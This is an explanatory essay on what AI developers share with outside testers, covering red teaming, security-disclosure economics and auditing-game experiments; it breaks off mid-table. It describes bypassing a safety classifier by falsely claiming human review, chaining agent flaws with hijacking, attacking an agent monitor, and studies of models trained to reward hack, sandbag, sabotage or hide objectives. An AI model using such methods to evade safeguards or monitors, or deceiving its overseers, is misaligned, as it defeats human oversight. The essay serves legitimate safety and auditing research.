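# What AI developers tell outside testers about known weaknesses and past data

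## Outside testers and what they can be told

Companies that build AI systems look for faults in them before and after release, and many also bring in outside testers. Much of this work is called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The term began in military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, and it came to AI through computer security, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Someone red teaming a chatbot might start with a description of what the model should never do, then try different prompts until the model does it. As CSET points out, this can prove that a weakness exists but can't show that there are none, so what testers find depends heavily on where they look.

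Where outside testers look depends partly on what the developer has told them. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. She opens an ordinary account, hides the request in a cipher and gets a refusal. She can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter, how close she came to getting an answer, or whether the company had already blocked this trick. So she chooses what to try next more or less at random.

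Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shared details of its safeguards (the measures that stop a system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions) with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the safeguards' design, the vulnerabilities Anthropic had already documented, and its content rules, down to specific prohibited requests. The testers could also watch live scores from the classifiers, the separate models that screen conversations for harmful material. With these scores, a tester could see whether each rewording of a request came closer to getting through. Anthropic said it shared this information so that testers could aim at promising areas "rather than searching blindly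 for weaknesses".

Among other things, the government testers found that they could bypass the classifier entirely by inserting a false statement that a human had already reviewed the material. UK AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tooling and safeguard details, and said that its evaluations had benefited. But Anthropic reports no comparison with testers who lacked the documents, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed.

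### Who the testers are

A developer recruits some outside testers and never meets others. It sets the terms for the red teamers it contracts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's external red teamers as a mix of individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms. OpenAI chooses which version of the model they see and writes their instructions, which may cover the model's known limitations and the safeguards already in place. For exploratory work, it often lets them test as they like. Even a recruited tester may therefore start with a long briefing or with hardly any.

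Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which assesses whether advanced models could be dangerous, and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, often examine both a company's model and its argument that the model is safe. They also test the company's defences. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

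Government institutes bring national-security expertise that companies mostly lack. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to find security problems and improve how people measure AI security. This kind of testing depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

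Bounty hunters take part in a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report faults that meet published rules. Contest entrants attack a model in a public competition, usually for prizes. Both groups start from whatever the organisers choose to publish. Anthropic values bounties for the volume and variety of reports, and turns to specialist teams to find subtler attacks.

Some academics test without asking the developer, using the public product like any other customer, and publish what they find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that researchers already evaluate AI on a wide range of topics without non-public information, which makes such work easier to scale. Uninvited outsiders also check company documents. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological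 risk and argued that a third party could judge it properly only with all the non-public data behind it and answers to follow-up questions.

Developers have more control over some of these groups than others. A developer can sue a contractor who leaks, but it may not learn an academic's name until the paper comes out. Anyone arguing for sharing therefore has to specify which testers they mean, because a good reason to tell METR something does not by itself justify telling every bounty hunter.

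### What a developer could tell them

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds of non-public information a company might give testers and sets out three levels of disclosure for each: minimal, substantial and comprehensive. A recurring problem in the paper is that any information that saves testers time would also save attackers time.

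A list of known weaknesses is the clearest example of information that could help both testers and attackers. A tester can skip what the company already knows, check that the fixes hold, and look for similar faults. An attacker could exploit the unfixed weaknesses and use the fixed ones as hints. Even entries that look harmless may be useful to either. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and at first thought them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A developer's list of issues it considers minor might include others that can be combined in this way.

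It is a little surprising, then, that Charnock and colleagues put a list of "types of incidents tracked and known vulnerabilities" at the minimal depth of disclosure. They don't make clear whether the list would describe each vulnerability or only name its type. The difference matters a lot because a heading such as "encoded requests" only gives a tester an area to investigate, while the working prompt is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

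Safeguard designs include the structure of the filters, the score at which they block a message, and the rules they enforce. A tester who has these details can study one component at a time and find what it misses. OpenAI gave UK AISI details of its safeguard design and let it read the chain of thought, or written-out reasoning, of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off certain protections during testing, including the system that bans accounts. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. An attacker with the same material could word a request to score just below the blocking threshold. OpenAI says that malicious users without such access would have found some of these failures much harder to reach, which is some reason not to assume that attackers could easily exploit every fault found this way.

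Internal test results let outsiders check a company's claims and spend their time on what the company did not test. A company may share as little as a yes or no answer. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Or a company may share full reports and transcripts of internal red teaming. These could show whether a reassuring score reflects what the model can do or only what it does with the safeguards on, but they could also contain details about particular pathogens or prompts that defeated a safeguard.

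Past interaction data, meaning records of what users, testers or agents did with a system and how it responded, overlaps with those transcripts but covers much more. Brundage and colleagues include system logs, bug reports and user complaints among the things a company could open to an auditor. Such records could show which attacks people actually try, how often a fault recurs, and what happens in long sessions that testers wouldn't think to script. An attacker would search them for jailbreaks that worked. They also contain other people's private information, which a list of weaknesses mostly doesn't. Data from red teaming is easier to release, and Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* mentions one public dataset with hundreds of thousands of downloads.

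Access to training data helps a tester guess what dangerous knowledge a model has picked up and trace a fault to its source. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who examined widely used training sets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. If the data leaked, a competitor may be the most likely to benefit, since it could copy the company's methods of selecting data. An attacker could presumably also learn which sources the model is trained on and plant text in them.

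### Access to a model and information about it

Casper and colleagues also provide the terms usually used to describe a tester's access. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and can train the model further. Grey-box access is partial access between these two. Outside-the-box access means information about the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and internal test results.

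An auditor might suspect a chatbot of sycophancy, or pandering to its users' views. With black-box access, she can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the answers. If they match, she has learned only about the questions she asked. With white-box access, she can test whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from the model's internal state. If it can't, Casper and colleagues argue, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. With outside-the-box access, she can see how the company trained the model. If the people who supplied its training data came from an unrepresentative group, she would have an idea of which biases to look for.

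White-box access to a model does not include outside-the-box access to information such as the developer's file on known weaknesses. A tester could hold every weight and still not know that the company found a fault in March and patched it in April, because the weights don't record that history. According to a table by Casper and colleagues, white-box access allows every kind of attack on the model but no study of the data or methods behind it, while outside-the-box access allows that study but no attacks.

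Researchers define these kinds of access differently, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but typically not the training data. Brundage and colleagues class custom fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own examples) as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. A company's announcement that it gave a tester "deep access" may therefore not make clear what the tester had access to.

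Access is also easier to take back than information. A company can let a tester run computations on a model through a controlled interface, keep the weights on its own servers, and close the interface afterwards, but it can't make the tester forget a vulnerability. Charnock and colleagues raise the related worry that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

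### Private disclosure and publication

A developer can give outside testers information that it does not release to the public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same internal access as its own risk teams in October 2026. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything about its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Private access took the place of full publication. It did not cover customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

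Brundage and colleagues defend the general idea, arguing that many details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They think the public is better served by an independent reader who sees the full version and can vouch that the cuts in the published one are reasonable. The drawback is that two organizations then hold the confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests or audits at least once a year and automated workflows that escalate any alert left unresolved for twelve hours.

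Testers may not be free to share what they learn. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Under the 2026 arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact narrow categories of information before publication. According to CNA, SecureBio has more limited access and still needs approval to publish. Nobody tells the uninvited academic anything, but she has signed no agreement with the company about what she may publish.

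Testers sometimes tell developers about more than faults. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration, after a year of red teaming Claude, gave Anthropic a curated list of signs that a conversation concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.

Evidence about what developers tell outside testers has to answer two questions. The first is whether sharing information improves testing enough to justify the risks. The second is whether developers refuse because they fear someone will exploit the information or because they have too little to gain from helping. An experiment can partly answer the first question by giving the information to one group of testers and withholding it from another. Motives are harder to establish, because a company that simply doesn't want to make the effort has every reason to cite security.

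## Why a developer would share or refuse, in theory

A developer that won't show testers its file of known weaknesses can always say that attackers might get hold of it. Whether this is a good reason depends on whether the file would help attackers more than defenders, a question security researchers were arguing about long before chatbots existed. Economists have a separate explanation for why companies withhold information, which would apply even if there were no attackers.

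### When secrecy protects a system

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system should cause no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, the short piece of information used to lock and unlock messages, has to stay secret. Armies lose equipment, and spies bribe clerks. An army can quickly replace a lost key, but if it relies on a secret design and loses that, it has to invent a new cipher and retrain everyone who uses it. Most civilian encryption now follows Kerckhoffs's principle and uses published methods.

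The principle is advice to engineers to design systems that would survive exposure. It doesn't follow that an engineer who has failed to do so should publish the plans. It is also hard to say what corresponds to the key in a chatbot. The score at which a filter blocks a message is a bit like a key, since the company can change it easily. But if the model itself tends to give way to a certain kind of argument, changing that may take a lot of new training or may be impossible. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a model that is safe only while nobody notices such a tendency is badly designed, but the company still has to decide whom to tell about the weakness.

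Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to work out when telling people helps. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that contradict each other. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. His solution was to ask two separate questions about any piece of information. One is how much it would help attackers who might otherwise have missed the weakness. The other is how much it would help defenders, who might learn how to fix the weakness or learn that they have it. The answers give four situations:

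| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A military base that announced where its traps were would help only attackers, because its own soldiers already know. Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect outsiders to find and fix faults, and expect attackers to learn little that they couldn't have found anyway. Information sharing is a harder case because disclosure can help both sides. For example, if the FBI has information that the CIA needs and an enemy could also use, it makes sense to tell only some people.

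Swire thought computer security usually differs from the military case because attackers can try again. An earlier draft, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains this with a pit covered by leaves. A trespasser may fall in once, but if he survives, he will walk around it next time, and he may tell his friends or post its location on the internet. The owner can restore some of the surprise by digging several pits, or by filling in old ones and digging new ones between attacks. Hackers can probe firewalls, encryption and mass-market software repeatedly and with little effort, so secrecy doesn't protect these for long.

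Like a firewall, a public chatbot is open to repeated attack. Anyone can open an account, try a hundred wordings of the same request and post the one that works. But a chatbot usually runs on the company's own computers, which gives the company some control over these attacks. In an exchange with Swire on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs to. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. A company that hosts its model can ban accounts and change its filters between attacks. If it releases the weights, attackers can practise on their own copies indefinitely.

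Attackers learn less from some defences than from others. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can walk past many times without learning that it is there. A filter that refuses a request is like the pit, because the attacker sees the refusal and rewords the request. A monitor that quietly flags the account to staff is more like the camera. A developer therefore has more reason to keep its monitors secret than its filters, although OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research attack the monitor on its internal agents.

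All of this is hard to apply because it depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. Swire conceded to Adam Shostack, a blogger who had reviewed the paper, that this is often hard to estimate. He also took Shostack to be saying that a hacker needs only enough information to get started and can find the rest by trial and error. Swire accepted that, to the extent that this is right, there is less reason for secrecy.

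None of this makes a strong case for telling everyone. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many separate users to protect, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no one who can make them install a fix. Those conditions describe packaged software but mostly don't apply to a hosted chatbot, because the company can repair it for all its users at once and can tell METR or UK AISI in private. The company still needs outside help to find faults and design repairs, but a small group of good testers can provide that.

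There is some evidence that disclosing flaws publicly helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure brought a higher risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population. This is a reason to prefer private channels, though it doesn't show how often those channels leak.

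Sharing may even deter attackers. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* describes a paper by Schechter and a Harvard colleague, who argued that hackers avoid companies known to pass on data about attacks. A hacker who has spent time and money finding a way into common software doesn't want the first victim to warn the others. Attackers with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models might likewise avoid the companies that share such data, if they knew which ones did.

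### Weaknesses that can and can't be fixed

OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. An attacker who read about them a week later would have learned little, except perhaps where to look for similar flaws. Waiting a day before telling anyone does almost no harm, and after that the security case for keeping such a flaw from testers is weak. It is somewhat stronger if other companies' products still have the same flaw.

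Suppose that users can wear a model down in very long conversations, and that no known training removes the fault. If this information leaked, attackers could use it for as long as the model is in service, because the company couldn't release a patch. But users have long conversations anyway, so someone will probably stumble on the fault. Secrecy therefore delays discovery, and the delay is shorter when more people are probing the model.

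Defenders can use that time even if they can't retrain the model. The company could cap the length of conversations or add a filter that checks the whole exchange. A business that has connected the model to its email could limit what the model may send. This puts the unfixable weakness among Swire's information-sharing cases, where the information is valuable to both attackers and defenders. The developer has good reason to tell people who can help with a workaround or who need one, and to check carefully who they are. A developer that tells nobody and makes no other changes is relying on the kind of secret that Kerckhoffs warned against.

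### Why silence should look like bad news

Economists have studied sellers who know more than buyers about the goods. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that, under certain assumptions, a seller with poor goods shouldn't be able to make buyers assume they are average by saying nothing.

Grossman's example is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie, but he may say nothing or make a vague statement such as "at least three". If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. If he says "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with his statement, the seller does best to state the true number. Grossman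 thought it remarkable that this holds even for a monopolist.

Smith works through the same argument step by step in the Stanford slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose that students' grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and that only those with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. An employer will assume that a silent student has the average grade of the rest, 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by revealing their grade. Once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals theirs too, and so on. For this process to stop at some grade T, T would have to equal the average grade of the students at or below it. That average is lower than T unless T is the lowest possible grade, so no one above the lowest grade stays silent.

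Economists call this unravelling. In the survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) credits it to Grossman and to Paul Milgrom, who also published it in 1981. He calls it the basis for nearly all later research on the subject.

If the argument held for AI, a company with few, minor known weaknesses would show its records of them to outside testers, who would say publicly that they had read them. Customers and regulators would then think a little worse of the companies that hadn't shared theirs. The best of those companies would share to avoid suspicion, and this would repeat until only the company with the worst records had any reason to refuse. Developers don't behave this way, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for AI.

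One assumption is that anyone can easily check the seller's statement. Grossman contrasts a diamond's stated weight with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that "our safeguards are robust" is closer to the doctor's claim. The developer could say instead that 3 of 10,000 attempts got past them, but outsiders would need to know what the attempts were, and checking that takes the kind of access testers are asking for.

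Grossman's answer for goods that are hard to describe is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds good cars, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious if it won't. A developer could in principle promise to pay for the damage whenever its safeguards fail, but that would be expensive for a product whose weaknesses it only partly knows.

### When silence pays

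Unravelling also assumes that disclosure is free. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost is enough to stop it. In the student example, revealing a grade might cost the equivalent of 0.3 of a grade point, say in fees for a certificate. A student would then reveal her grade only if her grade minus 0.3 is at least what an employer would assume from her silence. With evenly spread grades, the cut-off is 2.6. Students below it average 2.3, so a student with exactly 2.6 gets 2.3 whether or not she pays for the certificate. If the cost rises to 0.5, the cut-off rises to 3.0, and at a cost of 1.0 nobody reveals a grade.

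The employer knows that the silent students, as a group, have lower grades than the others, and he marks them down accordingly. They stay silent anyway because the certificate would cost them more than being marked down does. So a developer might refuse even if everyone treated refusal as a bad sign.

The calculation works the same way whether disclosure would take an engineer's time, benefit a rival or help attackers do damage, and an outsider couldn't tell from the silence which of these was the reason. It unrealistically assumes that the cost is the same for every student. For weaknesses it probably varies, since the worst ones tend to be both the most embarrassing and the most useful to attackers. Developers are therefore more likely to stay silent about serious weaknesses, and their silence is harder to interpret.

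Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. A company may therefore find it easier to withhold a vague impression that its model misbehaves than a measured failure rate.

Unravelling can also fail when disclosure costs nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager knows anything. Suppose that a quarter of the students never received their grades and can't prove it. Every student with a grade below about 2.67 can now stay silent. Half of the silent students never received their grades, which average 3.0, and the other half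 are hiding grades that average 2.33. An employer who can't tell the two groups apart has to treat each silent student as a 2.67, which is higher than any of the hidden grades.

An AI developer can plausibly claim to have no data on a weakness, because many organisations really don't look. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems. When a company says it has no record of how its model behaves with suicidal teenagers, that may be true, but a company that has such a record and doesn't like what is in it can give the same answer. A rule that made developers state what they had tested for, without giving results, would make such a record harder to hide. It might also discourage a few developers from testing.

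Smith points out that Dye's explanation works poorly when managers clearly have the information, and the costs of disclosure are then a more likely reason for silence. For example, the largest AI companies clearly test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so if one of them withholds its results, nobody will assume it never ran the tests. Dye's explanation seems more useful for odd model behaviours and for smaller companies.

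According to Smith, managers often volunteer bad news. This is hard to explain with any of these models, because they assume that managers care only about the current share price. But a manager may also want a reputation for candour or worry about a later lawsuit. Anthropic's public account of how government testers got past its classifier, for example, is hard to see as an attempt to look good in the short term.

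Verrecchia also points out that firms often do better if they commit to a disclosure policy before they know what the information will be, rather than deciding each time. The policy can be to disclose everything or nothing. A developer that agrees by contract to show its evaluator every internal test result can't later hold back the embarrassing ones, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess what a refusal means.

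### Five reasons to refuse

Suppose an academic asks a company for every conversation in the past year in which a user got past its safeguards. The security team might refuse because the records contain working jailbreaks, and the research managers because a rival could see how the safeguards work and copy them. The press office might refuse because the academic could publish the most embarrassing examples, and the lawyers because the users never agreed to let a stranger read their conversations. Or perhaps nobody objects, but the request goes unanswered because preparing the records would take an engineer two months and nobody's promotion depends on it.

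A company could truthfully say that it refused "for fear of exploitation" whether it feared attackers, rivals or critics, but these fears are quite different. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, argues that a firm's incentive to disclose rests on two largely independent judgements, one about security and one about competition. A method of cleaning training data might be worthless to an attacker and worth millions to a rival, while a prompt that gets nerve agent instructions out of everyone's models would be useful mainly to an attacker.

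Swire also expected companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society. This seems to contradict Grossman, but the two are compatible if disclosure harms the company that discloses. Grossman's monopolist loses nothing by telling buyers how many apples he is selling, whereas a software company that explains how its product works may help others compete with it.

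The reasons also call for different remedies. A locked reading room and a background check would deal with most of the worry about attackers, but the academic could still describe what she had read, which would worry the press office. A veto over publication would address that. Removing names and other personal details might satisfy the lawyers, although conversations can identify people in ways that are hard to strip out. If nobody wants to do the work, money or a legal duty is more likely to help. The terms a company insists on are therefore some evidence of what worries it. Anthropic's 2026 agreement with METR excludes customer data and model architecture, which suggests concern about privacy and rivals.

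### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. They describe no real company, and only the comparison between cases matters.

A developer is deciding whether to give a tester its list of known weaknesses. With the list, the chance that someone finds and fixes a certain flaw rises by 20 percentage points (D = 0.2), and fixing it would avoid 100 units of harm (h = 100). The list has a 5% chance of leaking (q = 0.05), and a leak would do 40 units of harm (k = 40). Preparing the list costs 2 (c = 2), and the bad publicity from whatever the tester reports costs 3 (r = 3). The developer bears a fifth of the harm from a flaw or a leak (s = 0.2), through effects such as lost customers and lawsuits, and other people bear the rest.

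The developer gains from sharing if sDh is greater than sqk + c + r. Society as a whole gains if Dh is greater than qk + c. The second condition omits r, the developer's loss from bad publicity, on the rough assumption that customers gain as much from being better informed as the developer loses in reputation.

| Case | Developer's benefit | Developer's cost | Society's benefit | Society's cost |
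|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2, q = 0.05 | 4 | 5.4 | 20 | 4 |
| s = 0.5, q = 0.05 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| s = 0.5, q = 0.6 | 10 | 17 | 20 | 26 |

When the developer bears only a fifth of the harm (s = 0.2), it refuses to share the list, although sharing would benefit society considerably. If a new liability law raises s to 0.5, the developer shares the list. If leaks are also very likely, it refuses again, and refusing is then better for society too.

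In the first row, better security would not persuade the developer to share, because even with no chance of a leak its benefit would be 4 and its cost 5. It would share if its own part of the harm rose above about 28%, or if someone paid most of the cost of preparing the list. But in the last row, with s at 0.5, better security would be enough if it brought the chance of a leak below 25%.

Society would accept a chance of a leak of up to 45%. When the chance is between the developer's limit and society's, the developer refuses though it ought to share. If asked, it would truthfully blame the risk of a leak, since it would share if that risk were low enough. But without the 5 units for preparation and bad publicity, it would accept a chance of up to 50%, slightly more than society would.

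If a weakness can't be fixed, a leak might do 100 units of harm, and telling a tester might raise the chance of a useful workaround by only 5 points. Society would gain 5 units from sharing and lose 7. If careful vetting cut the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, the loss would fall to 3 and sharing would be worthwhile. The case for vetting is therefore stronger for unfixable weaknesses than for ones a developer can patch quickly.

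The formula leaves out competitors and privacy, which is often a legal limit that a company can't trade off against other things. It also assumes that the developer bears the same share of the harm from a leak as from an undiscovered flaw. I doubt this, because it is obvious who is to blame for a leak but may not be for a flaw that nobody found.

### What each explanation predicts

If fear of attack explains most refusals, developers should guard information more closely the more useful it is to an attacker. They should withhold working prompts for faults they haven't fixed, but be fairly willing to share patched faults, overall failure rates and lists of topics already tested. They should also share more with testers who pass a background check or agree to work in a secure room. They should share older information more readily too, since a jailbreak that stopped working a year ago is of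 little use to an attacker.

If developers withhold information because they have little incentive to share it, they would probably withhold harmless information too. A list of topics the company has already tested would save an outside tester weeks and help an attacker very little, but someone has to compile it. Offering a secure room for viewing the information would probably make little difference. Sharing would probably increase when a law requires it, someone pays for it, or a scandal makes customers ask questions.

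A company worried about critics would likely release good results and hold back bad ones, even when the bad ones contain nothing dangerous. If it were worried about rivals, it would likely guard its training methods most closely and object to testers who also work for competitors.

These predictions often coincide. A serious weakness that the company hasn't fixed is dangerous and embarrassing, and writing it up is tedious, so a refusal to discuss it fits almost every explanation. Vetting is also ambiguous, because vetted testers usually sign confidentiality agreements, which limit public criticism as well as the spread of jailbreaks. A company that opens up after a scandal may be responding to pressure, or it may have learned that its weaknesses were more dangerous than it thought. Obeying a disclosure law reveals little about motive, since a company that is truly afraid of attackers will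 obey it too.

Cases are informative when the explanations predict different behavior. If a company withholds results that are embarrassing but useless to an attacker, security can't be the reason. If it readily shares a dangerous technique that works equally well on its competitors' models, and so doesn't single it out for blame, embarrassment is probably why it withheld other results. Another test would be to offer a company a secure room and vetted testers, but no control over what they publish beyond removing dangerous details. A company that cares only about attackers should accept.

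### What testers keep from developers

Testers also have information they need to keep from developers. Suppose a tester has written 500 questions to find out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. If the developer gets hold of them, it can train the model to refuse all 500. The model will then get a perfect score, but it may still answer a similar question that wasn't in the test. This could also happen by accident if the questions end up in the developer's training data along with other saved conversations.

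A tester who examines a hosted model has to send her questions to the company's computers, so she depends on the company's promise not to keep them or train on them. She could run the test on her own computers if she had the model's weights, but those are among the things a company is least likely to share.

Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the tester can compromise by publishing her method, including what she tests for and how she scores the answers, and keeping only the individual questions secret, as the key. Each question works best the first time, like Swire's pit, and she can write new ones if they leak.

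Secrecy on the tester's side has drawbacks too. A developer that hears only that its model failed can't repair the fault or tell whether the test was any good. It might reasonably suspect that a tester who never shows her questions has written bad ones, just as Grossman's buyers suspect a silent seller. The tester could avoid this by sharing some of the questions the model failed and keeping back others like them. After the repair, she can use the ones she kept to check whether the developer fixed the weakness or only the examples it saw.

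## Experiments on whether better-informed testers find more

The worked example assumed that seeing a developer's list of known weaknesses raises the chance of finding and fixing a flaw by 20 percentage points. That figure was invented, and the case for sharing the list depends on it. If the list makes no difference, even a small risk of a leak is reason enough to keep it private. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a developer's real list to some human testers and not to others. But several experiments vary something else testers might have, such as access to the model's internals, permission to train it, or the results of earlier tests.

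### The evidence in 2024

When Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough, most academic work on testing AI had used models that anyone could download. The evidence that having a model's weights helps testers find faults was strongest for image classifiers. A tester with the weights can calculate which tiny changes to a picture will push the model towards a wrong answer, while a tester without them has to guess or send the model many queries to estimate those changes. Attacks that use the weights are much better at finding faults, and researchers who study image classifiers mostly use them.

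For language models the evidence was more mixed. The same calculation is harder to use on text, because a pixel can get slightly brighter but there is nothing halfway between two words. Prompts written by people were still among the most effective attacks. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should have the weights anyway, because attacks computed from them look nothing like what a person would write and so expose different faults. They also pointed out that work on open models had produced several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret.

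Fine-tuning may be a better reason to give auditors deeper access. Several research groups have found that a small amount of further training on harmful examples can undo a model's safety measures almost entirely. An auditor who can train the model may therefore uncover dangerous abilities that it doesn't show in conversation.

Casper and colleagues relied mostly on reasoning for their claims about documents and internal test results. For example, they argue that developers can spend weeks or months working out how to fine-tune a model properly, so an auditor would save time by using their code. This is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements of how much such information helps.

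### Four teams and a hidden objective

An auditing game is one way to measure how well testers find faults. Researchers train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers can then check whether the testers found it, whereas in ordinary red teaming nobody knows how many faults the testers missed.

Many later auditing games build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking. This means getting high scores from the system that grades a model during training, whether or not its answers are good. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it.

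So people can sometimes find a model's hidden objective. But four teams are too few to show which information helped teams succeed. If one team has less access than the others and only one team fails, there is a one-in-four chance that it will be that team even if access has no effect. Teams also differ in skill and in what they happen to try first.

To measure the value of training data and weights separately, a game would need some teams with only the data and others with only the weights, ideally several of each. If the same teams have both, their results can't show how much each one helped. Companies would find this comparison useful because they can grant one without the other.

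These games are hard to repeat with more people because a player who has learned the answer can't play again. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same problem to an AI agent with tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and examining the model's internals. It solved the game 13% of the time. It tended to stick to an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel, with no added access, and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. A company might likewise gain more by inviting several testers to work separately than by telling one tester more.

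### Games in which more access helped little

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team, the investigators, more access partway through a game. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. An opposing team prepared five models. Two sandbagged and three were benign, but some had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The investigators knew they were looking for sandbagging and had a weaker model, which they knew was benign, for comparison.

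In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three benign models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

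Being able to train the models also helped, because training on a single correct example was enough to bring out the full abilities of both sandbaggers. But this training sometimes improved the benign models too, so the investigators couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. Fine-tuning therefore seems very useful for learning what a model can do, but less useful for learning whether it was hiding anything. The game is a limited test of access because only one team played, it got extra time along with the extra access, and its opponents were trying to mislead it, which a developer sharing information in good faith wouldn't do.

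Investigators did much better in an exercise at Anthropic, where the models did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an AI agent together examine three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and accused neither benign model. How well a model conceals its fault may matter more than how much access the investigator has.

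AuditBench is a much larger experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 odd behaviours into a language model in four different ways, which gave them 56 models. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. Some of the results were:

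| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
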